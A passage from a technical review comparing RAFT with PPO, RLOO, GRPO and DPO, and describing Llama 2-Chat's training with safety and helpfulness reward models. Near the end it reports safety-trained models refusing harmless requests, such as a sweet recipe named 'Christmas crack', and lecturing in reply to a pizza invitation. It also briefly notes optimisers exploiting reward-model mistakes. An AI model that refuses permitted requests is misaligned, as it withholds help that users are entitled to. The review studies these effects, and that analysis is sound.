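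The study is less helpful on whether RAFT forgets more than PPO. Lin and colleagues plotted reward against lost ability for RAFT, PPO and DPO, but they did not rank RAFT against PPO. Because PPO collapsed in many runs, any such ranking would partly reflect which of its checkpoints survived. They found RAFT consistently better than DPO, but they note that this comparison isn't fair because DPO doesn't train on the reward plotted on one axis.

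A later paper, *Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024), blends each RLHF update with the direction in which SFT had moved the weights, and reports a higher reward and less forgetting than merging once after training.

The choice of reward also seems to affect the size of the alignment tax. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) trained models by PPO with hand-designed rewards, then tested them on many other language tasks. Performance on those tasks fell less when the reward checked that an answer was relevant to the question and applied different criteria to different types of question. Removing either component made the drop clearly larger. The study did not include RAFT, but RAFT would select its training answers by the same scores, so a reward that overlooks relevance would probably reduce its performance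 on other tasks too.

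## How it fared in later comparisons with other training methods

Dong and colleagues compared RAFT with a version of PPO that they had trouble keeping stable. Other researchers have since tested RAFT or similar methods against PPO and its successors, with conflicting results. In chat and summarisation with learned reward models, these methods did clearly worse than PPO in one study and clearly better in another. On tasks where a program can check the answer, they nearly matched the best reinforcement learning methods in one study and trailed them by 8 to 13 points in two others. Differences in how each team ran the methods seem to explain much of the conflict.

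### One round against PPO, with human judges

*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), published a month after the first RAFT paper, compared several ways of training a chat model on human preferences. All of them started from a LLaMA-7B model that the Stanford team had fine-tuned on 10,000 instructions with example answers. Crowdworkers compared pairs of this model's answers to another 10,000 instructions, and the team trained a reward model on their choices. To evaluate each finished model, crowdworkers compared its answers to 805 test instructions with those of OpenAI's Davinci003.

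The method closest to RAFT was expert iteration. The model wrote 16 answers to each of 20,000 new instructions, and the team fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring ones. They did this once, which amounts to a single round of RAFT with a very large batch.

| Model | Human win rate against Davinci003 | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 44.3% | 278 |
| Expert iteration | 45.7% | 458 |
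| Best-of-16, no further training | 51% | 565 |
| PPO | 55.1% | 624–683 |

Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points. PPO's 9.4-point lead over expert iteration is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but expert iteration's 1.4-point gain over SFT could be. Expert iteration achieved only about a fifth of best-of-16's gain. It did better when language models imitating crowdworkers supplied both the training comparisons and the evaluation judgments, achieving about half of PPO's gain.

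PPO worked well here partly because the team had set it up carefully. They initialized the critic from the reward model, which worked much better than initializing it from the SFT model. They also set λ, which controls how much PPO relies on the critic rather than the actual rewards, to 1, the value that relies on the critic least. PPO was also faster, reaching its best performance in under two hours on eight A100 GPUs after generating 20,000 to 41,000 answers. Expert iteration generated 320,000 answers, which took about four hours, and then needed up to another hour of fine-tuning.

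Dubois and colleagues also tried a variant of Quark, which repeatedly draws a batch of answers and trains only on the group with the highest rewards. Apart from an added penalty for drift, it resembles the April version of RAFT with pooled ranking. Rewards rose during training, but the simulated judges preferred its answers to Davinci003's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 36.7% for the SFT model. This result is consistent with pooled ranking working poorly for chat, but the team did not test that explanation.

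The study has two weaknesses as a test of RAFT. First, a RAFT run normally repeats the round 10 to 18 times, each time with answers from the improved model. Second, the win rates in the table rise with answer length. The crowdworkers chose the longer of two answers 62% of the time, so some of PPO's lead may come from length.

### Repeated rounds, with GPT-4 as the judge

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, tested RAFT with fresh answers throughout training. The team, mostly from Cohere, argued that PPO is needlessly complicated for RLHF and recommended RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which has no critic. Like RAFT, RLOO draws $K$ answers to each prompt, but it trains on all of them. The weight of each answer is its reward minus the average reward of the others:

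$$w_i = R(x,y_i) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \ne i} R(x,y_j).$$

In the earlier example of a user asking how to read a neighbour's email, RLOO would weight the refusal at 1.30, the vague answer with a hint at 0.23, the partial instructions at −0.30 and the full instructions at −1.23.

The team trained Pythia-6.9B, an open model, to summarise Reddit posts and to chat, and trained LLaMA-7B only to chat. The chat data was HH-RLHF, which Dong and colleagues had also used. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts with reference answers from the dataset. The first three columns of figures are win rates in percent.

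| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Chat, Pythia | Chat, LLaMA | Answer length in tokens (chat, LLaMA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, K = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 61 |
| RAFT, K = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62 |
| RLOO, K = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 59 |
| RAFT, K = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 53 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 17 |

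RAFT beat PPO in all three columns, by 4.5 to 31.3 points. The largest gap, with LLaMA, is hard to take at face value because PPO's answers averaged 17 tokens, about one short sentence, and GPT-4 was told to choose the more helpful response. Vanilla policy gradient keeps PPO's critic but sets λ to 1 and drops the cap on each update. With LLaMA, it scored 20 points higher than PPO, so these settings account for much of PPO's deficit. It still lost to RAFT in all three columns, by 1.3 to 11 points.

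Length may also help explain why the two studies disagree about PPO. Apart from DPO, the LLaMA win rates rise almost exactly in order of answer length, as they did in *AlpacaFarm*. PPO's answers were the longest of any trained model's in *AlpacaFarm* but the shortest in this study. A better model may write more, so this doesn't prove that the judges rewarded length itself. Length is less of a problem in the summarisation results, because GPT-4's instructions for that task called for concise summaries. Those results probably give this study's fairest estimate of RAFT's lead over PPO, which was 4.5 points at K = 2 and 5.6 at K = 4.

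RAFT lost to RLOO in every comparison with the same number of answers per prompt (K). Averaged over the three columns, the gap in win rate was 5.3 points at K = 2 and 2.4 at K = 4. A win rate from 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the differences in chat at K = 4 (1.6 and 0.8 points) could be due to chance. RLOO with K = 2 matched or exceeded the reward of RAFT with K = 4, so RAFT needed about twice as many samples to reach the same reward. The team did not test the 8 to 32 answers per prompt that Dong and colleagues used, and it is unclear whether the gap would keep shrinking, since RLOO also improves with a larger K.

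The study supports the original paper on fluency. The LLaMA model trained with RAFT at K = 4 had a perplexity of 30.1 on the replies people preferred, compared with 40.4 for the model trained with PPO. RLOO did slightly better than RAFT, at 27.6.

### The KL penalty and noisy rewards

Ahmadian and colleagues also found two conditions under which RAFT did noticeably worse than RLOO. One was a strong KL penalty, which is meant to prevent drift from the reference model. When they trained Pythia for chat with K = 2 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, both methods drifted equally far, but RLOO earned a higher reward. At 0.25 and above, RAFT earned less reward and drifted further than RLOO.

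This is probably because RAFT's penalty only affects which answer is chosen for training. When two answers tie after the penalty, RLOO gives both a weight of zero and doesn't update the model, while RAFT still trains on one of them at full weight. A team that needs to keep a model close to its starting point therefore has good reason not to rely on RAFT's penalty.

In the other condition, the team made the reward noisy by adding random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 5 to the scores. At 3 and 5, RAFT's reward fell much more than RLOO's.

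In the noise test by Dong and colleagues, RAFT held up better than PPO, but they drew 32 answers per prompt for RAFT and only one for PPO. Their random noise had a standard deviation of 1. Both teams tested that level, and neither reported a serious loss for RAFT. This result is consistent with the one above if methods that compare several answers to a prompt tolerate noise better than PPO does, and RLOO tolerates heavy noise better than RAFT.

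A rough calculation shows why heavy noise hurts RAFT. Judging from the original chat data, true scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of about 1.2. With noise of 1, ranking two answers by their noisy scores picks the better one 78% of the time. This falls to 62% with noise of 3 and 57% with noise of 5. RAFT trains on the top-ranked answer at full weight however noisy the scores are, so as the noise grows, its training data becomes closer to a random sample of the model's own output. In RLOO, the noise adds a random amount to each answer's weight. These amounts are unrelated to the answers' content, so they tend to cancel over many prompts, while the useful part of each weight stays the same size.

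### RAFT as a baseline in mathematics

In 2025, Xiong and colleagues, who included some of RAFT's original developers, compared RAFT, as a baseline, with newer methods for training models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. They drew problems from a collection of about 860,000, sampled four answers to each, and had a program compare each final result with the known solution. Because answers were scored only as right or wrong, RAFT kept every correct answer and skipped any problem where all four were wrong.

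The researchers tuned each method separately and tested the models on three sets of mathematics problems. The figures are percent accuracy averaged over the three sets, with 16 attempts per problem.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LLaMA-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8 | – |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
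| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

Plain RAFT came within 0.2 points of PPO on the Qwen model and 1.0 on the LLaMA model, though it used no critic and trained only on correct answers. It trailed GRPO by 4.0 points on Qwen and 2.5 on LLaMA.

RAFT++ is the team's improved version. It addresses a problem that arises when the developer makes several updates on one batch of answers. After the first update, the model is no longer the one that wrote them. RAFT++ measures the change for each token as a ratio,

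$$s_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that wrote the answer. For the answers it keeps, RAFT++ maximises the average of $\min(s_t,\,1+\epsilon)$ instead of the log-probability.

Suppose a token had a probability of 0.50 when the model wrote it, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. Once updates raise the probability to 0.60, the ratio reaches the cap of 1.2, so raising the probability further brings no gain until the next batch, whereas plain RAFT would keep raising it. If updates to other tokens instead lower the probability to 0.25, the ratio is 0.5 and the token counts half as much as in plain RAFT.

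RAFT++ takes both the ratio and the cap from PPO, so it is a little less simple than RAFT. It needs the cap, because training with the ratio alone went worse than with plain RAFT. Ahmadian and colleagues had found the cap unnecessary in PPO because it applied less than 5% of the time. Xiong and colleagues suggest that those rare cases matter because the ratio can then be far from 1, and a single unbounded update can do a lot of damage.

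RAFT++, which still discards every wrong answer, closed 3.8 of the 4.0 points between RAFT and GRPO on the Qwen model and 1.7 of the 2.5 points on the LLaMA model. On the Qwen model, GRPO's use of negative samples and its other differences from RAFT++ together account for only 0.2 points.

#### A fast start, then a plateau

RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, but slowed sharply after about 100 iterations, and GRPO eventually passed it. Over the same period, the entropy of the RAFT++ model fell much faster than that of the GRPO model. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, and a model with low entropy writes nearly the same solution every time. Xiong and colleagues attribute the slowdown to this loss of variety, since a model that no longer tries different approaches stops finding better ones.

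The idea was tested on the LLaMA model by loosening the cap on how much an update can raise a token's probability, from 1.2 to 1.28 times its old value. The cap mainly restrains unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it reaches the 1.2 cap, while one at 0.9 never reaches it, because 1.2 times 0.9 is more than 1. With the looser cap, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ scored better late in training.

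RAFT may also lose variety by training on problems the model has already solved. If all four answers to a problem are correct, RAFT trains on all of them, while GRPO gives them zero weight. Because RAFT weights the answers equally, these updates cancel out on average, but each one makes the sampled answers more likely at the expense of equally correct answers that were not sampled.

#### Which wrong answers help

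Some negative samples made training worse. REINFORCE gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, so when all four answers to a problem were wrong, it made all four less likely and had no correct answer to make more likely. Removing such problems improved REINFORCE more than any other single change the team tried. Removing problems with only correct answers helped little by itself, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, added almost nothing.

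GRPO automatically skips problems whose four answers are all right or all wrong, because equal rewards give every answer a weight of zero. Xiong and colleagues concluded that this filtering, rather than GRPO's reward scaling, explains most of its advantage over REINFORCE. Their Reinforce-Rej, which is plain REINFORCE with both kinds of problem removed, matched GRPO and stayed closer to the starting model at the same accuracy.

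### A larger gap on a counting task

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, September 2026) tested whether filtering also explained GRPO's advantage over RAFT by giving a RAFT-like method the same filtered prompts, and found that this did not close the gap.

The problems were counting puzzles. Each one starts with a range of integers, applies several filters and transformations, and ends with a calculation such as a count or a median. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, trained with low-rank adapters. For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model generated 192 solutions to each training problem before any fine-tuning, and Chaudhry then trained it on all the correct ones. GRPO instead sampled new solutions at each of its 300 steps.

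| Training problems | Rejection sampling | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 |
| 73 that the starting model sometimes solves | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 |
| The same 73, with three rounds of sampling | 70.1% | 77.8% | 7.7 |

The untrained model scored 67.3%, so a single round of rejection sampling barely changed accuracy. The last two rows use the 73 problems from the mixed set that GRPO could learn from at the start. Restricting rejection sampling to these problems lowered its score by 2.7 points, although Chaudhry had predicted it would recover most of GRPO's advantage.

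Chaudhry had published neither a new method nor a rival one, and took care not to handicap the baseline, rejection sampling, which got 27 trial runs to find good settings while GRPO got none. Chaudhry fixed the hypotheses and the criterion for success before training began, but only for the 10.9-point comparison, in which GRPO also had more samples (19,200 against 14,016). Chaudhry decided to run the comparisons on easy and mixed problems, which used equal numbers of samples, and to try three rounds after the test results were known.

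Those three rounds recovered 3.2 points, about 30% of the largest gap. The repeated version used fresh samples, but it also trained on more solutions and for more steps, so any of these could explain the gain. The 30% figure is rough because testing the same model on a different machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points.

Nearly all of GRPO's benefit came on harder problems. The untrained model solved 29% of the hardest third of the test, the rejection-sampling models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. One cause is that rejection sampling kept every correct solution, so most of its training data came from easy problems. In the mixed set, 34 of the 100 problems were hard, but they accounted for only 595 of the 7,961 solutions, about 7%. Keeping one solution per problem, as the original RAFT does, would have raised their share to around 30%. Chaudhry suggests that limiting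 the number of solutions per problem might narrow the gap, but did not test it.

### Code verifiers, and how many answers to keep

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) did test a limit on a different task, training models to judge code without running it. Each prompt gives a programming problem and two to five candidate programs, and the model must reason about them and pick the only one that is fully correct. Random guessing succeeds 32.1% of the time.

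The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the team drew new ones after every update, so stale samples could not have held RAFT back. These are the results for a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RAFT on all correct responses | 51.2% |
| RAFT++ | 60.4% |
| RAFT on at most five correct responses per prompt | 67.2% |
| GRPO | 80.5% |

Limiting each prompt to five training examples added 16 points, more than most of the differences between methods in this field. Without the limit, an easy prompt can contribute 16 examples and a hard one only one, a ratio that the limit reduces to at most five to one. The team did not test a limit of one.

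The 9-point gain of RAFT++ over plain RAFT is hard to explain if the RAFT++ run also drew new responses after every update, because the ratios $s_t$ would then all be 1 and the correction would have no effect. In that case, the gain must come from something else, perhaps the way the RAFT++ loss averages over tokens, or chance. The team did not have the resources to repeat runs with different random seeds.

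Even the best version of RAFT trailed GRPO by 12 to 13 percentage points in accuracy at all three model sizes tested (1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters). At the smallest size, much of this gap seems to come from responses that never reached a usable verdict, which were counted as wrong. The RAFT model reached a verdict in 73% of its responses and the GRPO model in 99%. Dividing each model's accuracy by its rate gives an accuracy of about 44% for RAFT and 45% for GRPO among responses with a verdict, though this comparison favors RAFT if its responses without one were mostly to harder problems. GRPO's reward included a penalty of −1 for a response in the wrong format. RAFT could only leave such responses out of its training data, which evidently did not stop the model from writing them.

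RAFT's reward rose steadily in training at 1.5 billion parameters, but at larger sizes it levelled off and even fell, while GRPO's kept rising. This weakens the claim that RAFT is more stable than reinforcement learning, because the model can still get worse even though a loss without negative samples cannot diverge to infinity.

RAFT cost \$12.91 per training step at the largest size, and GRPO cost \$36.99, but the team used different software for the two methods, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from RAFT itself. DPO, trained on a fixed set of responses, cost less than RAFT, at \$7.09, and scored higher, at 73.9%. At 1.5 billion parameters, however, DPO did worse than guessing.

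### Why the studies disagree

The studies used different versions of filtered fine-tuning, and the size of the gap to reinforcement learning varies accordingly.

| Study and task | New answers | Answers kept per prompt | Lead of RLOO or GRPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian and colleagues, chat and summaries | every batch | best 1 of 2 or 4 | 5.3 or 2.4 |
| Xiong and colleagues, mathematics, Qwen | every 1,024 prompts | all correct, of 4 | 4.0 (0.2 over RAFT++) |
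| Chaudhry, counting | once | all correct, of 192 | 8.4–10.9 |
| Chaudhry, counting, repeated | three times | all correct, of 64 | 7.7 |
| Venkatkrishna and colleagues, judging code | every update | up to 5 correct, of 16 | 12.1–13.3 |

Repeating the rounds of training clearly matters. The method's two weakest results relative to its starting model came from single rounds, in *AlpacaFarm* and on the counting task. The number of prompts matters too. Xiong and colleagues used 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry trained for several passes on solutions to at most 100, which makes it easier for a model to memorise them.

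Neither factor explains the results for the code verifiers, which had 50,000 prompts and constantly fresh samples. The task itself may be the reason. A model rarely reaches the correct number in mathematics by accident, but a code verifier that picks from two to five programs will often be right by luck, and RAFT then trains on faulty reasoning as if it were sound. GRPO will sometimes reward the same reasoning, but it also penalises it when it leads to a wrong choice. This would be another case of RAFT performing badly with a noisy reward, though none of these studies tested the explanation directly.

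The versions of the rival methods also varied in quality. Venkatkrishna and colleagues gave GRPO several refinements published after the original method, and the PPO in *Back to Basics* was much weaker than the one in *AlpacaFarm*. Researchers also tended to report good results for their own methods. The group behind RAFT found it competitive, and the group that recommended RLOO found it best.

The harm from discarding wrong answers varies between comparisons, most of which also change other things, such as whether the size of the reward counts. Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect more directly in 2025, in work that Chaudhry summarises. Training only on correct answers made the model succeed more often on one attempt but less often when it had many attempts. Training only against incorrect answers often matched GRPO. Like the fall in entropy, this suggests that negative samples are useful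 mainly because they rule out mistakes without narrowing the model to a few solutions.

### How far this carries over to chat

The results on prompt filtering carry over poorly to chat training. A learned reward model almost never gives two chat answers the same score, so there are no prompts on which all answers are right or all are wrong. GRPO then has no automatic filter, and RAFT trains on the best answer to every prompt, even if all the answers are bad. Limiting the number of answers per prompt is also unnecessary when a developer keeps only the best one.

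A more powerful optimiser is also less certain to help in chat. When a program checks the final number, a higher reward almost always means more correct answers. Chat training relies instead on a reward model, which makes mistakes, and a method that raises the score faster may also exploit those mistakes sooner. In *AlpacaFarm*, the human win rates of PPO and best-of-K rose with the reward up to a point and then fell. Ahmadian and colleagues did not study this problem, so some of RLOO's extra reward may not have made human judges prefer its responses.

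The loss of variety probably carries over to chat, since it comes from training only on the highest-ranked responses and not from the kind of reward. Its effects may differ, because a mathematics model needs variety to find solutions to problems it cannot yet solve, while most chat prompts have many acceptable answers that the model can already write. Repetitive answers are still a fault in a chat model.

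The result for code verifiers that returned no verdict may be the most relevant for chat developers, who often want to stop behaviour such as rambling or helping with a harmful request. Unlike RAFT, RLOO and GRPO can directly lower the probability of such behaviour whenever it appears in a sampled answer that scores below average.

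## Released chat models trained this way, with safety and helpfulness reward models

In July 2023, three months after the first RAFT paper, Meta released Llama 2-Chat, a set of chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. For most of the project, its developers used rejection-sampling fine-tuning instead of PPO, which OpenAI had used. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) describes the training in detail, including how the developers handled answers that are helpful but unsafe. The HH-RLHF experiments had not settled how to handle such answers, because they reported only one average reward for all prompts.

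### Why Meta trained two reward models

Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two qualities can conflict. Bomb-making instructions, for example, can be helpful to the person who asked for them. A single reward model would have to judge both qualities and also recognise which prompts were attempts to draw out something harmful. For the helpfulness data, annotators wrote ordinary requests and chose the more helpful answer. For the safety data, they wrote prompts meant to provoke unsafe behaviour and chose the safer answer. The two sets eventually held about 1.4 million comparisons, compared with about 166,000 in all of HH-RLHF by the team's count.

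The team trained one reward model mainly for helpfulness and another mainly for safety, then tested each on both helpfulness and safety comparisons. Clear-cut pairs are those in which the annotator rated one answer significantly better than the other.

| Reward model | Helpfulness pairs | Safety pairs | Clear-cut helpfulness pairs | Clear-cut safety pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 62.8% | 80.7% | 89.9% |
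| Safety | 56.2% | 64.5% | 64.6% | 94.3% |

The safety model was only 6 percentage points more accurate than chance on helpfulness pairs. The helpfulness model did nearly as well as the safety model on safety pairs, probably because its training data included many of them. It fell behind mainly on clear-cut safety pairs, where its error rate was 10.1%, compared with 5.7% for the safety model.

Accuracies in the sixties are lower than the 75% that Dong and colleagues reported on HH-RLHF, but most of Meta's pairs were hard to rank. In 82% of the safety comparisons, both answers were safe or both were unsafe, and on these the safety model matched the annotator's choice 57% to 60% of the time. When only the preferred answer was safe, it matched 94% of the time. Telling safe answers from unsafe ones is the most important ability for choosing among several answers to a harmful request.

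The safety model's loss also had an extra term that trained it to separate safe answers from unsafe ones. This term raised the share of unsafe answers scoring below 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 73% to 90%. It also made it more reasonable to use a single safety threshold for all prompts, because an ordinary reward score has an arbitrary zero point.

### Four versions without PPO

Meta trained five successive versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, as new comparisons arrived each week. For the first four, the team fine-tuned on the best of K answers from the latest model, as in RAFT's December version, and did not use PPO.

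Meta's schedule differed from that of Dong and colleagues, who ran 10 to 18 short rounds against a fixed reward model, each continuing from the last. Meta ran a few large rounds, started each new version from the base model, and updated the reward models between rounds on comparisons of the newest models' answers. These updates should limit reward over-optimisation. To check for this, Meta also scored its models with a more general reward model trained on public data. The two sets of scores did not diverge, and Touvron and colleagues suggest the repeated updates may be why.

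The team also had to raise the sampling temperature as training went on. For a model after RLHF, the best temperature for drawing 10 to 100 answers was between 1.2 and 1.3, higher than any Dong and colleagues used. Preference training had made the model's answers to factual questions more alike, although its answers to creative prompts stayed varied. A developer who keeps the same temperature in every round may therefore have less varied answers to choose from as training continues.

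Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for selection. At this stage, the two smaller released models were trained on its selected answers rather than their own. Dong and colleagues had obtained a higher reward with a similar arrangement, training GPT-Neo-2.7B on answers from LLaMA-7B. Touvron and colleagues did not measure how much the smaller Llama models gained from training on the larger model's answers.

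For the fifth version, the team applied PPO to the model that selection had produced. Meta had enough memory to run PPO, but text generation was initially about 20 times too slow because the training software had split the model's weights across machines. The team fixed this by gathering the weights on each machine before generating. One iteration on the largest model then took about 330 seconds, so a run of 200 to 400 iterations took 18 to 37 hours.

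### Combining the two scores

PPO needs one reward per answer. The team got it by switching between the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$:

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if prompt } x \text{ has a risk tag, or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15,\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The risk tag marks prompts that might draw out an unsafe answer. The threshold is a backup for prompts without a tag. On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe, but the threshold missed 45% of all unsafe answers.

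The paper's appendix has real scores to try this on. A user is about to take part in a comedy roast and asks for some "hilariously spicy" jokes. Answer A supplies crude insults, with a request not to hurt anyone. Answer B refuses and recommends gentler humour. (The two came from models trained on different amounts of safety data, but the rule works the same way for two samples from one model.)

| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward with a risk tag | Reward without a tag |
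|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, crude insults | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B, refusal with advice | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.94 | 0.41 |

Ranking by helpfulness alone would select A. The combined rule selects B whether or not the prompt is tagged, because A's safety score is below the threshold. The appendix also includes a slightly milder set of insults, which scores 0.18 for safety and 0.66 for helpfulness. B beats that answer by 0.94 to 0.18 if the prompt is tagged, but loses by 0.66 to 0.41 if it isn't. For an untagged prompt, a difference of 0.13 in the safety score therefore reverses the outcome, so the rule relies heavily on the right prompts being tagged.

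When a prompt has no tag, the rule also compares scores from two different reward models. One heavily safety-trained chat model answered an invitation to get pizza with a lecture about respecting other people's tastes. The lecture scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness, so its reward is 0.04. An unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.10 would get a higher reward.

Touvron and colleagues give this formula only for PPO. For selection, they say they used the "best reward model accessible at the time of the experiment". Their safety chapter suggests that this was the safety model for risky prompts, because they trained that model for the safety part of RLHF and reused the adversarial prompts for sampling in that part.

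In one procedure, the model answered an adversarial prompt twice, once normally and once with an added instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant". The team trained the model on the original prompt paired with the second answer, but only if the safety reward model scored that answer higher than the first. This amounts to best-of-2 sampling with a safety reward. They needed this check because the added instruction sometimes made good answers vague.

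The safety model probably ranked the answers to adversarial prompts and the helpfulness model ranked the rest. It is unclear whether a very low safety score could also disqualify an answer to an ordinary prompt during selection, as it could in PPO. The team also rescaled the combined reward before PPO to keep training steady, but selection would not need this rescaling.

### The version that got worse at rhyming

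RLHF-V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Until then, Touvron and colleagues had trained each version only on answers from the one before it. For later versions, they added the best answers from all earlier rounds. They report that this solved the problem and improved performance considerably, but they give no figures.

They also leave the cause open. One plausible explanation is that each version was trained from the base model again, so V3 could learn to write verse in a chat only from its fine-tuning data. If the answers selected from V2 included few good rhymes, nothing else would have made up for it. A reward model that gives little weight to rhyme would let this weakness through. Ordinary RAFT does not go back to the base model, but it carries a similar risk because each round trains only on the latest top-ranked answers. Keeping the earlier ones takes almost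 no extra work, since they are already on disk as pairs of prompt and answer.

The team noticed the lapse by reading the model's poems. At about the same version, the team's own reward models began scoring Llama 2-Chat above ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety. As with the alignment tax, a rising average reward hid the decline of one skill.

### How the finished models compared with ChatGPT

During development, Meta mostly judged its models with its own reward models, after checking that their average scores rose with human quality ratings. These reward models may favour Llama 2-Chat, because Meta had trained it to score well on them. GPT-4, a more neutral judge, rated Llama 2-Chat less favourably but still preferred the final version to ChatGPT in more than 60% of comparisons.

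Human evaluation produced the closest result. Three annotators compared each pair of answers to about 4,000 prompts and chose the one that was more helpful while also being safe and honest. The 70-billion-parameter model won 36% of the comparisons with ChatGPT (a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5), tied 31.5% and lost 32.5%.

That 3.5-point lead is fragile. Meta had given ChatGPT the same system prompt as Llama 2-Chat, and when it removed the prompt, Llama's win rate rose from 36% to 44%, a change more than twice the size of the lead. The annotators also agreed less when two models were close, and the test prompts included no coding or reasoning tasks.

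To assess safety, annotators rated answers to about 2,000 adversarial prompts from 1 (a severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful). Every size of Llama 2-Chat had a violation rate similar to or lower than ChatGPT's. The violation rate alone can make a model that says very little look better than it is. Falcon, an open model that often replied in a sentence or two, had about as few violations as an unreleased 34-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, but its average rating was much lower. Touvron and colleagues warn that the content standards probably favoured their own models.

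Safety training also led to some refusals of harmless requests. The team fine-tuned the pretrained model on about 900,000 helpfulness samples plus varying portions of about 100,000 safety samples. More safety data raised the safety scores while the average helpfulness score stayed level, so the average did not reveal the refusals. Refusals of ordinary requests remained very rare, at 8 cases or about 0.05% with all the safety data. But on 210 harmless prompts chosen because they sound dangerous, the refusal rate ranged from 15% to 27%, rising with the amount of safety data. One model declined to give a recipe for "Christmas crack", a sweet, and explained the dangers of crack cocaine instead.

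### How much of this came from selection

No version of Llama 2-Chat isolates the effect of the selection step. Between the first SFT model and RLHF-V4, Meta also collected far more comparisons, improved its reward models, wrote new prompts and added other kinds of training data. Any of these could have produced part of the gain.

Much of the progress did not require PPO. The model overtook ChatGPT on Meta's own reward scores before Meta added PPO to the training, and in the experiment with safety data, fine-tuning alone raised the safety scores. But neither result shows that the best of K answers makes better training data than an ordinary answer from the same model. The smaller models might have improved by copying any of the 70-billion-parameter model's answers.

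Touvron and colleagues plot the gap between the best and the median reward among up to 100 answers, and describe it as the potential gain from selection. The gap grows with the number of answers. It measures how much selection raises the reward of the training examples, but it is a poor guide to how much of that gain the trained model keeps. In the RAFT runs, the model kept only part of the gain.

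A proper control would be a second model trained on randomly chosen answers to the same prompts. *GraphForge* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, uses this design. It compares three copies of one SFT model, each trained on the same 462 tasks with one of up to four attempts at each task. The first copy was trained on the attempts that a well-informed judge rated highest, the second on those rated highest by a judge with less evidence, and the third on random attempts. All three had the same training budget, so any difference between them comes from the choice of attempt. The design doesn't capture everything a developer gains from selection, because even the random attempts came from tasks on which the best attempt had scored above 0.95. A similar test on Llama 2-Chat would have cost little compared with the rest of the project.

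### Weighing several rewards at once

Meta's rule uses one reward or the other for each answer. In February 2024, Wang, Lin and colleagues, a group that included some of RAFT's developers, tried adding rewards together, with weights that the user can change. *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* calls the method Directional Preference Alignment and applies it to helpfulness and verbosity, because models trained for helpfulness alone tend to write too much.

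Their reward model scores each answer on both qualities, from 0 to 100, and the combined reward is

$$R = v_1 r_{\text{help}} + v_2 r_{\text{verb}}, \qquad v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1.$$

Suppose one answer scores 70 for helpfulness and 65 for verbosity, and a shorter one scores 62 and 40. A user who cares only about helpfulness has weights of 1 and 0, so the longer answer wins by 70 to 62. With weights of 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity, the shorter answer wins by 25.6 to 17.

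During training, the team drew five random pairs of weights for each prompt, wrote each pair into the model's instructions, sampled 16 answers and kept the one with the highest combined reward. This taught the model to connect the numbers in its instructions with a style of answer, so one model could serve users with different tastes. The team ran four rounds of this on Mistral-7B, an open model. Like Meta, the team restarted from an earlier checkpoint each round, in this case the SFT model. To reduce forgetting, it used the dataset's original answers for about 15% of each round's data. Each round took about 60 GPU-hours.

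Wang and colleagues compared their model with Zephyr-β, which other developers had trained with DPO from the same SFT model. Their model did clearly better on their own reward model's scores, since it could be more helpful at the same verbosity. When GPT-4 judged the answers, it was only about as good as Zephyr-β. They attributed the discrepancy to differences between the two judges' preferences. The method had fitted its own reward model closely, but the gains did not fully carry over to GPT-4's judgments. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a follow-up, still uses their reward model for scoring.

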